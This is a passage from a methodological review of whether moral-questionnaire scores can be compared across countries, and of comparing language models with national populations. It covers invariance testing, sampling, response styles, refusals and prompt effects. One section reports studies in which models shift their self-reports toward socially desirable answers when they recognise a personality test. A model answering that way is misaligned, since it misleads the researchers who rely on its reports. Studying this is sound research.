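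Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, found problems in comparing countries on an index that combines the items on homosexuality, abortion and divorce with answers about gender equality, children's independence and political participation. That result applies to the whole index, and the three moral items might be more or less comparable by themselves.

The items on dishonesty are hard to compare across countries when the answers hardly vary. If nearly everyone in a country answers "never justifiable" for bribery, the item can't correlate strongly with anything, so its loading will look low there even if people understand it exactly as people elsewhere do. A model for ordered answers reduces this problem, but not if almost nobody chooses the other options.

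Many comparisons with language models use the items one at a time, and a single item can't supply evidence that it is unbiased.

### Why a factor model can't test a single dilemma

The same limitation applies to the trolley problem. If people in country B rate pushing the man off the footbridge as more acceptable than people in country A do, the gap could come from a higher intercept or from a real difference in attitude, and ratings of a single dilemma can't show which.

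Separating the items' loadings from their error variances takes several items. Three items give six variances and covariances, which is exactly enough to estimate three loadings and three error variances but leaves nothing to check the model against. Four items give ten variances and covariances for eight parameters, so the model's fit can be tested.

Researchers could give each person several dilemmas and analyse the answers as a scale, as they can with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which describe several violations of each foundation. But this works only if the dilemmas all measure the same trait. Oshiro and colleagues point out that sacrificial dilemmas mostly capture how averse people are to harming someone for a greater good, and that a person might accept such harm out of sadism rather than concern for the greater number. In the original English data, answers to classic dilemmas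 correlated only about 0.3 in absolute value with the instrumental harm subscale.

The Moral Machine has more structure, because each crash varies several features at once, including the number, age, sex and social status of the characters. Researchers summarise a country's answers with an average effect for each feature. For age, it is

effect = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

averaged over everything else that varies. This is a property of a group, not a score for a person. A visitor normally judges 13 crashes in a session, and only a couple of them focus on any one feature. That is too few answers from each person to estimate a separate trait for every preference.

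### What evidence of equivalence a dilemma could have

The most direct evidence comes from testing whether people in each country understand the scenarios. For trolley problems, researchers can ask participants what would happen if they did nothing, whether pushing the man would certainly stop the trolley, and whether they believed the story. For the Moral Machine, researchers can check whether participants recognise the drawings of an executive or a homeless person.

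Comparing answers to two versions of a dilemma removes some biases that affect both versions. Among the native-language readers in the bilingual experiments, the share who would flip the switch was 63 points higher than the share who would push the man. If a translation raised both shares by 5 points, the difference would still be 63. The comparison doesn't remove a bias that affects only one story, and a bias common to both could shift the shares by different amounts if one is near 0 or 100 percent. Even so, a claim that people in two countries both distinguish pushing from switching is much safer than a claim about which country is more willing to push.

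Researchers can also vary the story. If A is more willing than B to sacrifice one person to save five in a trolley story, a flood story and a mining story, the gap is unlikely to come from something specific to trolleys. If the gap appears in only one of the three, the story is the more likely cause. As with questionnaires, randomly assigning bilingual people to language versions can show how much the wording contributes to the gap.

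The Moral Machine assigns features at random, which allows two further checks. Once the other features are balanced, the side of the screen a group appears on should not affect whether respondents spare it. Respondents almost everywhere should clearly prefer to spare more people rather than fewer, and a weak preference may be a sign of careless clicking.

Careless clicking shrinks every effect. Suppose the true effects in both country A and country B are 0.50 for sparing more people and 0.40 for sparing the young, but 20 percent of visitors from B click at random. B's observed effects are then 0.40 and 0.32. A language model with effects of 0.42 and 0.34 would look much closer to B than to A, although the two populations have identical preferences. The ratio of the two effects is 0.8 in both countries, so comparing the relative weight of features avoids this particular error.

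Without such checks, the safest uses of dilemma data are to report how many people in a country chose each option and which features of the dilemmas most influenced their choices. Comparing the size of an effect between countries requires evidence that people in each country understood the choices in the same way and answered with similar care.

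## What to conclude when an instrument fails the test

By the usual rules, researchers can't compare averages on a scale that fails the scalar test. None of the 14 translations of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale passed this test against English, and purity on the MFQ-2 exceeded even the looser limit for alignment. A researcher who follows these rules can't say which country's average a model is closest to on either scale. Some psychologists and political scientists think the rules are wrong. Their arguments are mostly about an index of values from the World Values Survey, but they apply to moral questionnaires too.

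### The case for requiring invariance

Leitgöb and colleagues state the standard view that invariance guarantees comparable scores, and that without it a difference between groups may be an artefact of the measurement. Unequal intercepts can create a difference, as in the invented loyalty scale, where country B scores 0.15 points above A although people in both are equally concerned about loyalty. They can also hide a real difference. If the latent mean in B were 0.21 standard deviations below A's, the same two raised intercepts would make the average scores equal.

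Leitgöb and colleagues cite a 2014 review which found that few comparative studies in the social sciences test invariance at all. They think an instrument that fails the test can sometimes still be used. Researchers can use simulations to work out how much bias it would take to change a particular conclusion.

### The arithmetic of closed scales

In 2021, Welzel, Brunkert, Kruse and Inglehart argued that much non-invariance comes from the limits of the answer scale, not from how people understand the items. When countries' averages differ widely, some fall close to the lowest or highest option, and this changes the correlations between items whatever the items mean to people there. They gave a mathematical proof and an illustration from survey data, which Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert summarise in *Against the Mainstream* (2023).

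The effect is easiest to see with yes-or-no items. If a share p of people say yes to one item and a larger share q say yes to another, the correlation between the two items can be at most

√[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

In a country where half the people say yes to each of two items, the correlation between the items can be as high as 1. In a country where 5 percent say yes to the first and 50 percent to the second, it can't exceed 0.23, even if everyone who says yes to the first also says yes to the second. Loadings depend on these correlations, so the two countries will probably fail the metric test.

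In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply that factor models for ordered answers already deal with this problem. Suppose people in two countries say yes to an item whenever their concern, plus a random error, exceeds zero. Concern averages 0 in the first country and 2 in the second, and both the concern and the error have a standard deviation of 1. About 50 percent then say yes in the first country and 92 percent in the second. The ordinary factor model gives the item a loading of 0.28 in the first country and 0.10 in the second, so the item looks biased. With enough items and respondents, a model for ordered answers would give the same threshold and steepness in both countries.

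Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert replied that they were mainly criticizing the mainstream version of the test, and that failing it is still inconclusive. This is reasonable, but an inconclusive failure doesn't show that the items are unbiased either. A researcher whose data fail the mainstream version should repeat the test with a model for ordered answers before attributing the failure to translation or culture.

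The arithmetic probably can't fully explain the problems with purity on the MFQ-2. It should affect countries with similar averages in similar ways, but Atari and colleagues singled out Argentina and not Ireland, New Zealand or Japan, whose averages are close to Argentina's.

### Constructs that cause their items and constructs composed of them

The factor model assumes that a trait causes the answers to the items. Psychometricians call such a trait a reflective construct. A formative construct is instead made up of its items. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption. A researcher can add up the units a person drinks as beer, wine and spirits even if beer drinkers hardly touch wine. The three amounts don't have to correlate, so poor fit to a factor model is no reason to distrust the total.

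Welzel and his colleagues say that two societies can reach the same total on a value index through different mixtures of opinions. Their own index of emancipative values, for example, combines opinions on quite different matters. If the totals are associated with the same outcomes, Welzel regards the different mixtures as interchangeable, which he calls compositional substitutability.

In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev objects that treating values as formative lets researchers declare that a concept exists without testing it against data. It also makes a middle score ambiguous, since 0.5 could mean tolerance of homosexuality without much regard for children's independence, the reverse, or a moderate amount of both. Welzel replied, in a response Rudnev published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), that by this reasoning medicine couldn't define health.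 Meuleman and colleagues add that Welzel's team gives too little theoretical argument for the formative approach and ignores how much harder it makes validating an instrument.

Treating an index as formative also doesn't remove the need for comparable items. If a glass of wine holds 125 millilitres in one country and 250 in another, counting glasses can give the wrong answer about which country drinks more, even though no latent trait is involved. With a reflective scale, researchers can use the other items to predict the answers to a given item, which can help reveal a faulty one. They can't rely on such predictions with a formative index, so they have to check each item by other means, such as interviews.

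Researchers can't really choose the formative reading for most moral questionnaires. According to moral foundations theory, people have separate moral concerns that shape their judgments, and Atari and colleagues discarded items that loaded weakly. The theory and this way of selecting items make sense only if the items reflect a concern. A researcher who relies on that assumption to build a scale can't drop the assumption when the scale fails. An index of the "justifiable" items in the World Values Survey is a better candidate for the formative reading, since it could simply be a count of the acts people condone.

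VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, thinks that both readings are usually wrong. A questionnaire generally captures several things with separate effects. Loyalty to one's family and loyalty to one's country might affect behaviour differently, with no single quantity called loyalty underlying them. He proposes a causal interpretation of the association between a composite score and an outcome that holds even when the assumptions of both models fail. This helps researchers who want to know whether loyalty scores predict something, but it doesn't make a difference of 0.1 between two national averages any easier to interpret.

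### Whether outside variables can vouch for a score

If invariance tests are a poor guide, researchers need another way to check a measure. Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, point out that items that correlate only weakly among individuals can still form an index that correlates strongly with other variables across countries. This is partly because random errors in individual answers largely cancel out in a national mean. Welzel concludes that measures are equivalent when they produce the same outcomes. *The mismeasure of culture* makes a similar argument using the General System Justification Scale, which measures how far people defend their society's existing arrangements. It argues that the expected links with other variables can establish meaningful differences between groups even when a scale fails the invariance criteria.

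The standard objection is that these links are only as good as the scores. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone in a country shares, and such a bias may itself follow the outside variable. Suppose that true concern for loyalty has no relation to national wealth, but people in poorer countries tend to agree more with statements of any kind. Write s(h) for the standard deviation of the true national means, s(b) for that of the biases, and r for the correlation between bias and wealth. If the biases are unrelated to the true means, the observed correlation with wealth is

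r × s(b) / √(s(h)² + s(b)²)

With r at −0.8 and equal standard deviations, the observed correlation is −0.57. The researcher would conclude that loyalty is stronger in poor countries, perhaps as predicted, and take this as evidence that the scale works. A bias can also hide a real correlation. If true loyalty correlated with wealth at 0.4 and had twice the standard deviation of the bias across countries, a bias correlated with wealth at −0.8 would reduce the observed correlation to zero.

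Several critics have demonstrated the problem. A simulation in the supplement to Sokolov's *The Index of Emancipative Values* shows how country-level bias can strengthen correlations between national averages. Meuleman and colleagues give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distort the conclusions. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) use two simulations and the World Values Survey's choice index, which covers homosexuality, abortion and divorce. Their criticism is milder than that of Meuleman's team, and they agree with Welzel that relying narrowly on a single statistical tool can mislead.

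Outside variables are a more convincing check on survey scores when they are unlikely to share the scores' bias. National rates of blood donation would be a better check on care scores than another questionnaire with the same answer scale, although donation also depends on how each country organises it.

### How much bias matters

Correlations between survey scores and outside measures can survive a bias large enough to ruin other conclusions. If 25 national means are spread evenly over one scale point, their standard deviation is about 0.3. Biases with a standard deviation of 0.15 that are unrelated to everything else would lower a true correlation of 0.70 with some outcome only to 0.63, a drop few researchers would notice. Each mean, however, would typically be off by 0.15, nearly four times the 0.04 that separates neighbouring countries. The scores would still show that loyalty correlates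 with the outcome, but they would be too inaccurate to identify the country nearest to a model.

*The mismeasure of culture* traces the demand for invariance to concerns about fairness when institutions use tests to select individuals, and argues that the underlying assumptions are usually irrelevant to comparing societies. The history may well be right, but in one respect comparisons of societies need more protection from bias than comparisons of individuals, because people within a country differ far more than national averages do. On the invented loyalty scale, a bias of 0.15 is about a fifth of the standard deviation of individual scores but half the standard deviation of the 25 national means.

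Bratt examined how much correcting for non-invariance matters in practice. He used questions on social and political trust from 11 rounds of the European Social Survey, covering 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. For each round, he compared countries' composite scores with scores from the alignment method. The correlations were between .994 and .999 for social trust and between .983 and .998 for political trust, although 20 to 41 percent of the political trust parameters differed between countries. Simple averages would have led to much the same conclusions about broad differences in trust.

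The agreement was weaker for changes within a country over time. For political trust, composite and aligned scores correlated at .904 in the United Kingdom and .786 in Belgium. The composite scores also looked more precise than they should. In every round, fewer of the countries' confidence intervals overlapped under composite scoring than under aligned scoring. Bratt warns that even a correlation of .98 can hide a large discrepancy for one or two countries, so he recommends plotting the scores as well.

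His data also contain a bias he knew about in advance. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in round 10 let people fill in the questionnaire themselves, while the others kept using interviewers. Expressed trust in those nine countries was lower than in the rounds before and after, but the other countries showed no such drop. The alignment method didn't detect this bias. Among the 23 countries that took part in rounds 9 to 11, the share of unequal parameters was lowest in round 10, at 6.9 percent for social trust and 18.3 percent for political trust.

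Bratt takes this as proof that passing an invariance test doesn't establish equivalence. It also makes his main result less reassuring. In round 10, composite and aligned scores still correlated at .995 for social trust and .994 for political trust, because the change of method had affected both types of score. Their agreement therefore shows that correcting for unequal items made little difference, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the items share.

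*To Check or Not to Check?* draws the more radical conclusion that invariance isn't necessary for a valid measure, because items may legitimately work differently in different groups. Suppose the two raised items in B on the invented loyalty scale are about loyalty to one's country. The standard analysis treats their higher intercepts as bias and finds A and B equally loyal. But if people in B really value patriotism more, the analysis has removed a real difference, and B is 0.15 points more loyal on the six kinds of loyalty the researcher chose to ask about.

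The statistical result is the same under both readings, so the answers alone can't show which is correct. The choice depends on what the researcher means by loyalty and on why the two items behave differently. If the translator simply chose a milder word for "loyal", for example, the higher intercepts are a bias under any definition of loyalty. Robitzsch and Lüdtke, whom Bratt quotes, similarly argue that testing invariance shouldn't replace the harder, non-statistical work of showing that the items are equivalent.

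Bratt quotes Funder and Gardiner as calling the prohibitive tone of the discussion "unhelpful, unscientific, and discouraging". They fear that researchers who collect data in several countries will find it harder to publish than those who survey students on their own campus, where nobody asks for an invariance test. This is a good argument against throwing data away, but it doesn't make a ranking based on those data more accurate.

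### A failed test as a finding

*Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats invariance as a claim about causes. In a causal diagram, arrows run from the country to the trait and from the trait to the answer. If the test fails, the country must also affect the answer by another route, which the researcher has to find. The preprint uses the example of acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements whatever they say. If people in B agree more readily, the diagram has a path from country to acquiescence to answer. A researcher who measures acquiescence separately can add it to the model and check whether the items then work alike among people with the same level of the trait and the same tendency to agree.

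The failure can also be more interesting than the comparison it prevented. The Chinese students' answers, which called spitting *bu daode* more readily than killing, would have invalidated a scale of immorality, but they revealed a difference in the concept itself.

The causal view makes the dispute more manageable because researchers can ask where the non-invariance came from, which is a more specific question than whether it matters. But they have to guess the source and to have measured it. Few surveys include a separate measure of acquiescence, and researchers can't go back and interview the people who answered an old survey.

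### Choosing a remedy

| Response to the failure | When it is reasonable | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the biased items | There is a known fault in a few items, and the rest still cover the construct | A narrower, less reliable scale |
| Free some intercepts | A few items differ, and there are sound anchors | Corrects latent means, not published averages |
| Use alignment | Many countries, with a few large biases | Fails if most items share a bias |
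| Keep only comparable countries | The countries fall into clear clusters | The nearest country may no longer be on the list |
| Make a weaker claim | The lower levels of invariance hold, or single items are sound | No ranking of averages |
| Abandon the comparison | The factors themselves differ, or the answer depends on the remedy | The original question stays open |

Dropping items is the simplest remedy, and it can be applied directly to composite scores. Without its two biased items, the invented scale gives A and B the same average. The share of the variance that comes from the trait falls from 86 to 80 percent, which is tolerable. The greater danger is that the scale will no longer cover the whole trait. If both dropped items concern the nation, the remaining four may measure only loyalty to family and friends. The researcher also has to recalculate every country's average, and the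 model's, from the same four items.

Freeing intercepts keeps all the items, but different pairs of countries may then be compared on different items. Suppose a researcher frees the intercept of the first of six items in country B and of the second in country C. Country A is then compared with B on items two to six, and B with C on items three to six. Each comparison may be sound by itself, but they don't measure distance in quite the same way. Alignment has the same weakness, because it gives little weight to whichever items are out of line in a particular pair of countries. *The mismeasure of culture* even prefers a plainly non-invariant scale to one with partial or approximate invariance.

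Chance may also partly determine which intercepts are freed. When Bratt followed 12 countries through all the rounds of the European Social Survey, a few items repeatedly had unequal parameters, such as the French item on whether people are fair. Many others had unequal parameters in some rounds but not in others. The MFQ-2's national samples are much smaller than his, so repeating the survey would probably turn up a somewhat different set of items.

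Some intercepts still have to be equal across groups. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) compares Black and White Americans in four surveys from 2008 and 2016, and finds that scalar invariance fails. It selects four anchor items, holds their loadings equal and lets their thresholds vary, on the grounds that this doesn't bias the comparison of latent means. But equal loadings alone can't determine a latent mean. With a loading of 0.7, an item average of 3.35 could come from an intercept of 3 and a latent mean of 0.5, or an intercept of 3.35 and a latent mean of 0. The data can't distinguish these two cases unless some thresholds are held equal across groups or the researcher adds another constraint.

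Researchers who want to place a language model on the corrected scale must also choose which group's intercept to use. Suppose an item has a loading of 0.7 everywhere and an intercept of 3 in A and 3.6 in B, and the model's average answer is 3.8. The model's level of the trait is (3.8 − 3) / 0.7 = 1.14 with A's intercept and 0.29 with B's. B's intercept is right only if the model has picked up the same bias as people in B, and nobody knows whether it has. Researchers can avoid this choice by dropping the item.

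Restricting the comparison to certain countries is sometimes better than repairing it for all of them. Leitgöb and colleagues describe mixture models that sort countries into clusters with the same loadings or intercepts, and a program that draws comparable countries as a connected network. If a language model is nearest to Peru among the Spanish-speaking countries in one cluster, that is a legitimate finding. Bratt is wary of leaving out countries to improve the fit, since this can amount to tailoring the data to the theory. The researcher should therefore have a reason for the selection besides the test result.

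A scale that passes the metric test supports weaker claims, such as comparisons of how concern for loyalty varies with age, but only if age doesn't affect answers to any item apart from its effect on that concern. If older people in B react strongly to the word "country" because they remember a war, the link between age and loyalty will look stronger there than it is, even though the loadings are equal. The researcher has to include age in the model and test for such effects.

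It is worth trying several remedies before choosing one. If a model is nearest to the same country whether the researcher keeps all the items, drops the biased ones or applies alignment, the choice of remedy matters little, although a bias common to all the items could still be producing the result. If each remedy gives a different nearest country, the data don't show which country is nearest, and the researcher should say so.

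For purity on the MFQ-2, for instance, researchers could leave out Argentina, try dropping the temple item, and check whether large gaps, such as the one between Egypt and Ireland, remain.

### What carries over to a single model

Many of the arguments against requiring invariance depend on having many countries, or many people in each, so they are much weaker when one side of the comparison is a single language model.

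A national mean averages out the quirks of hundreds of respondents. Repeated runs of one model are more like repeated answers from one person, so if the model treats a word oddly, averaging its runs won't remove the effect.

Validation against outside variables hardly carries over to language models. Welzel can correlate his index with democracy or education across dozens of countries, but a single model supplies only one data point. Researchers could test many models, but they would need variables that should correlate with a model's loyalty score, and wealth and education have no obvious counterpart in models. The most plausible candidate is the model's own conduct in situations that call for loyalty. Correlations across countries can't replace this evidence, because they show at best that the scale works in people.

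The same difficulty undermines compositional substitutability. Two societies that reach the same total through different answers may develop similar institutions, but there is no comparable evidence that a model and a society with the same total will behave alike. Matching totals could therefore hide a complete mismatch in the answers. A researcher who uses a formative index should also compare the model with each population item by item.

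The argument about closed scales also applies to language models, perhaps with more force, because models often give extreme and repetitive answers. If a model chooses 5 for every care item in every run, its answers have no variation for a factor model to analyse. A poor fit would then be weak evidence about whether the model understands the items as people do, and a score of 5 could mean either a strong concern or an overwhelming one.

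The view that a fixed set of items needs no invariance is also defensible, as long as claims are limited to the answers themselves. A researcher can always report, without assuming a latent trait, that a model's answers to these 36 statements, in these translations, are closer on average to those of people in A than to those of people in B. But most readers will take this to mean that the model shares A's moral outlook, and that inference needs the evidence that the standard view requires.

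## Matching samples, settings and use of the answer scale

Even a simple comparison of answers depends on who answered, under what conditions, and how they used the numbers on the scale. Better item wording doesn't remove differences in these factors. Many of these differences shift all of a group's answers together, and the invariance tests don't detect those.

### Who a country's score describes

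Most people who answer moral questionnaires come from universities, research websites or survey companies, and each of these sources reaches a different part of the population. Graham and colleagues validated the original MFQ on website volunteers who were about 80 percent American and 63 percent male, and who had typically finished college. Among the students in 27 countries who later answered the short form, women made up 23 percent of the sample in Bangladesh and 88 percent in Poland, so a difference between those two countries could partly be a difference between men and women.

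If one country's data come from a website and another's from lecture halls, the scores describe the people recruited through each channel rather than the two countries' populations. National surveys are safer. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that the WVS has more than 1,000 respondents in each country and translates its questionnaire into every language that at least 15 percent of the population speak as their first. Commercial online panels fall in between. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, recruited about 500 people per survey from such panels in Germany and the United States, and matched them to the population on traits such as age and gender. A sample like that has the right number of older women, but it includes only those who have signed up to answer surveys online.

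When a sample has the wrong mix of people, researchers can weight the answers. Each person's weight is

w = share of the person's group in the population / share of the group in the sample

The Polish sample had 221 students. If women are 52 percent of the population, each woman gets a weight of 0.52 / 0.88 = 0.59 and each man a weight of 0.48 / 0.12 = 4. About 27 men then supply almost half of the national average, which makes the average less precise. The effective sample size is

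n(eff) = (Σw)² / Σw²

which is about 99 here, less than half the number of people who answered.

Weighting also assumes that the people in a group who answered resemble those who didn't. If a Polish sample includes students but no farmers, weighting can't make it represent farmers. Weights for age and gender don't correct for differences in curiosity between people who visit a website about morality and people who don't.

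A model has no sample, so researchers can match it to a human sample only by giving it personas. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had the models fill in questionnaires about work. Switching a profile between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the difference of 0.46 between the real managers and non-managers. Switching the gender moved the answers by 0.06, and the employees showed no significant gender difference. Personas can therefore reproduce average differences between some groups, at least on questions about work.

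### Which settings a model can share

| Condition of the human survey | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|
| Order and grouping of items | The same order, in one conversation |
| Answer options, including "don't know" | The same options |
| Interviewer | None, although a prompt can describe one |
| Anonymity | None, since a model has no reputation among neighbours to protect |
| Paper or screen | None |
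| Year of collection | Partial: researchers can choose the survey year, but a model's training text spans many years |

Researchers often don't match conditions even when they could. People see a questionnaire as a whole, but models usually get one statement at a time. Splitting a questionnaire can change a model's scores considerably. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė split their questionnaires into separate prompts for each instrument, the scores of five models moved by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations on average. With a separate prompt for each subscale, one model's scores moved by 1.26 standard deviations.

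Changing the questions to avoid refusals creates another mismatch. To adapt the WVS for models, Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, left out questions on income, health and personal experience and made others less personal, for example by changing "your life" to "human life". The model and the human respondents then answer different questions, since a person may find meaning in human life in general but not in their own.

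Bratt's pandemic data suggest that an interviewer's presence can by itself change people's answers. Prompting a model with "your answers are anonymous" repeats the wording of a human survey without recreating the respondent's situation, because the model risks nothing by answering.

The survey year matters most for attitudes that are changing, such as those to homosexuality, but it can also matter when a survey coincides with an unusual event. The Lithuanian employees, for example, answered questions about their attitudes to change during the country's first pandemic lockdown, in March and April 2020. The WVS keeps most of its questions from one wave to the next, so a researcher can compare a model with several waves and check whether the country with the closest answers stays the same.

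### How people use the answer scale

People who tend to agree with any statement may be deferring to whoever wrote the questionnaire, or they may find it easier to think of reasons for a statement than against it. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that this bias is around 10 percent. People also differ in how often they choose the ends or the middle of the scale. In a 1995 study of high-school students, Chen, Lee and Stevenson found that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than Canadians and Americans, and that Americans chose the extremes most often.

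An invented example shows how such habits produce false differences. In each of three countries, A, B and C, 40 percent of people strongly favour a statement about care, 40 percent mildly favour it and 20 percent are neutral. For a statement about purity, 40 percent are strongly against it, 40 percent are mildly against it and 20 percent are neutral. On a five-point scale, people in A with strong views choose 5 or 1. In B, half of the people with strong views choose 4 or 2 instead. People in C use the scale as in A, but a tendency to agree adds 0.2 to the average for each statement.

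| Observed average | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Purity | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A reader would conclude from these averages that people in B care less about harm and more about purity than people in A, although the two populations hold identical views. Avoiding the extremes of the scale lowers the average on popular statements and raises it on unpopular ones, while agreement bias raises both.

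Baumgartner and Steenkamp estimated these effects in 2001 from consumer surveys in 11 European Union countries. Response styles accounted for an average of about 8 percent of the variance in scale scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28. On the invented loyalty scale, where individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.76, a difference of half a standard deviation in response style between two countries would by itself create a gap of about 0.1 points between their average scores. This is a rough extrapolation from individuals to countries, but 0.1 is more than twice the gap between consecutive countries in the earlier ranking of 25.

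Social desirability works differently, because it depends on what a statement is about. People present themselves as better than they are, and moral questionnaires ask about the things they want to be good at. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes the standard scales for detecting this, which include flattering claims that are rarely quite true, such as always being willing to admit a mistake. Someone who accepts many of these claims is probably giving flattering answers to other questions too. But the respectable answer differs between countries. People may exaggerate their concern for purity where religion is strong and play it down in a secular city.

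### Comparing oneself with one's neighbours

To rate how well "I am loyal to my family" describes them, people need a standard of loyalty, and the obvious one is the people around them. Heine and colleagues (2002) called the effect of this comparison on ratings the reference-group effect. Experts on both cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but ordinary rating scales did not show this. The expected differences became larger when the researchers changed the group with which respondents compared themselves. People of different cultural backgrounds in the same country also differed more than people in different countries, presumably because people in the same country use more similar standards.

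To see how much this can hide, let L be a country's true average, measured from a worldwide average of 0, and let r be the weight that people give to their own society as a standard. On a scale with 3 as its midpoint, a simple model gives

observed country average = 3 + (1 − r) × L

If two countries truly differ by 0.8 and r is 0.5, their averages differ by only 0.4. If r is 1, every country averages 3. Differences between people within a country remain, because those people all use the same standard.

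The MFQ-2 is susceptible to this effect because respondents rate how well statements describe them. A WVS question on whether bribery is ever justifiable involves less comparison with others. Nobody knows which standard a model uses. Without a persona, its ratings might be relative to people in general, the people who write most English text, or other AI systems. A model given a Japanese persona might rate the persona's loyalty by Japanese or American standards, and the same rating would mean different things in each case. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by naming the comparison group in the question, but then they also need human answers to the reworded question.

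### Socially desirable answers in models

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models changed their answers when the prompt revealed that they were taking a personality test. The study gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes. When GPT-4 received 20 items at a time instead of one, its scores moved towards the flattering end of all five traits, by 1.20 human standard deviations on average.

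Newer models can still shift their answers in the socially desirable direction. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 50 personas. Each persona was told either to answer honestly or to make a very good impression. On rating scales, the instruction to make a good impression moved scores significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. The models can therefore identify the answers that look good and give them on request. A comparison with a country depends on how far they do so without the instruction, which this result doesn't show.

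Weeber and colleagues tested language models with short descriptions of people that varied several features at once. This method reduces socially desirable answers in humans because it hides which feature the researcher cares about. In one survey, respondents rated how close a relationship they could accept with the person described. German respondents gave lower ratings to Muslims and, above all, to unemployed people. Some of the models reversed such preferences, for example by rating Syrians above Poles or Ukrainians. The effect was especially strong in models trained to follow instructions. Weeber and colleagues suspect that explicitly mentioning a disadvantaged group triggers answers learned in that training, because less explicit tests still revealed bias against such groups. Their 11 models were fairly small open ones, none newer than the Qwen3 series of 2025, so the largest current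 models may behave differently.

A precaution that works with human respondents can fail with a model. A model's tolerant answers would place it near the most tolerant countries on the list, whether or not it treats people the way those countries' citizens do.

### Order, labels and the pull of a word

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared nine early models with people on five known effects of question wording. None matched the human pattern on all five, and every model also changed its answers after changes to the questions that don't affect people's answers. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), eight wordings of the prompt produced inconsistent answers to 56.3 percent of WVS questions. But the inconsistencies were often small, since for 95.5 percent of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its neighbours.

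The order of the options still affects models' answers in more recent work. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of the prompts given to models that imitate demographic groups. The average answers moved towards the later options by about 20% of the scale's length. On a scale from 1 to 5 that is about 0.8 points, which is more than most of the gaps between countries that researchers want to interpret. Order effects in people are usually modest.

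For yes-or-no questions, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several influences on ten frontier models. He used 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The basic step is to ask about the same act twice, once as "do you approve?" and once as "do you oppose?". Let p(yes) be the probability that the model endorses the act when that takes a "yes", and p(no) the probability when it takes a "no". Then

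stance = p(yes) + p(no) − 1

pull towards "yes" = p(yes) − p(no)

If a model endorses a sacrifice 30 percent of the time in the first form of the question and 90 percent in the second, its stance is 0.2, slightly in favour, and its pull is −0.6. A researcher who used only the first form would record a clear rejection.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had an average pull of −0.91, so it answered "no" to almost everything. Varying the order of the printed options showed that −0.70 came from the word itself and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, looked almost unbiased at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, Luna had a pull of 0.42 towards whichever option affirmed the question. Reversing the options can't reveal that pull. All 23 configurations of the ten models had at least one measurable pull, though every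 pull was small in Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting.

Ratings were much steadier: across equivalent rating questions, the models' stances typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. A second model also inferred stances from free-text decisions, and these agreed well with the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. Free text avoids the influence of listed options, but it complicates the comparison with people, because the people in the survey chose from a list.

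These response habits can also depend on the language. Braun gave five models, the newest from January 2025, questions about legal texts. In English the models leaned towards "no" even when "no" meant agreement, but they showed no clear pattern in German or Polish. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for one in values. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that switching between Lithuanian and English moved newer models' item averages by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 between repeated runs in the same language. Their result doesn't separate the effect of response style from that of differences in meaning between the translated items.

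### Refusals and answers that hardly vary

How often models refuse to answer depends heavily on the subject. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, where 25 models described their own behaviour, every model refused less than once per 1,000 answers. Refusals were also negligible in the Lithuanian study. Models refused Wightman and colleagues' political and social questions far more often, and Huang had to analyse two dilemmas about veterinary care separately because some providers' models refused them.

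Leaving out refusals assumes that the model would have answered as it did in the other runs. Reporting a range avoids this assumption. Suppose a model refuses an item on a 1-to-10 scale in 20 percent of runs and averages 8 in the rest. Its average could be anything from 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6 to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.4. If the nearest country changes within that range, the item can't be used to determine which country the model is closest to. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) can remove the "don't know" option or the middle category to test how much the answers depend on them, but the main comparison should give the model the same options that people had.

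Models that do answer tend to use less of the scale than people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured this with the profiles of 100 real employees. The models avoided the extremes and chose the midpoint more often than the employees did. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers across items was 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for the employees. Agreement bias differed less. It was 0.24 standard deviations stronger in the models on average, though the difference ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

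Compression alone can change which country is nearest to a model. In the invented example, a model with exactly A's views but answers compressed by the same proportion would score 3.8 on care and 2.2 on purity. Those scores are 0.2 from B's and 0.4 from A's on both statements.

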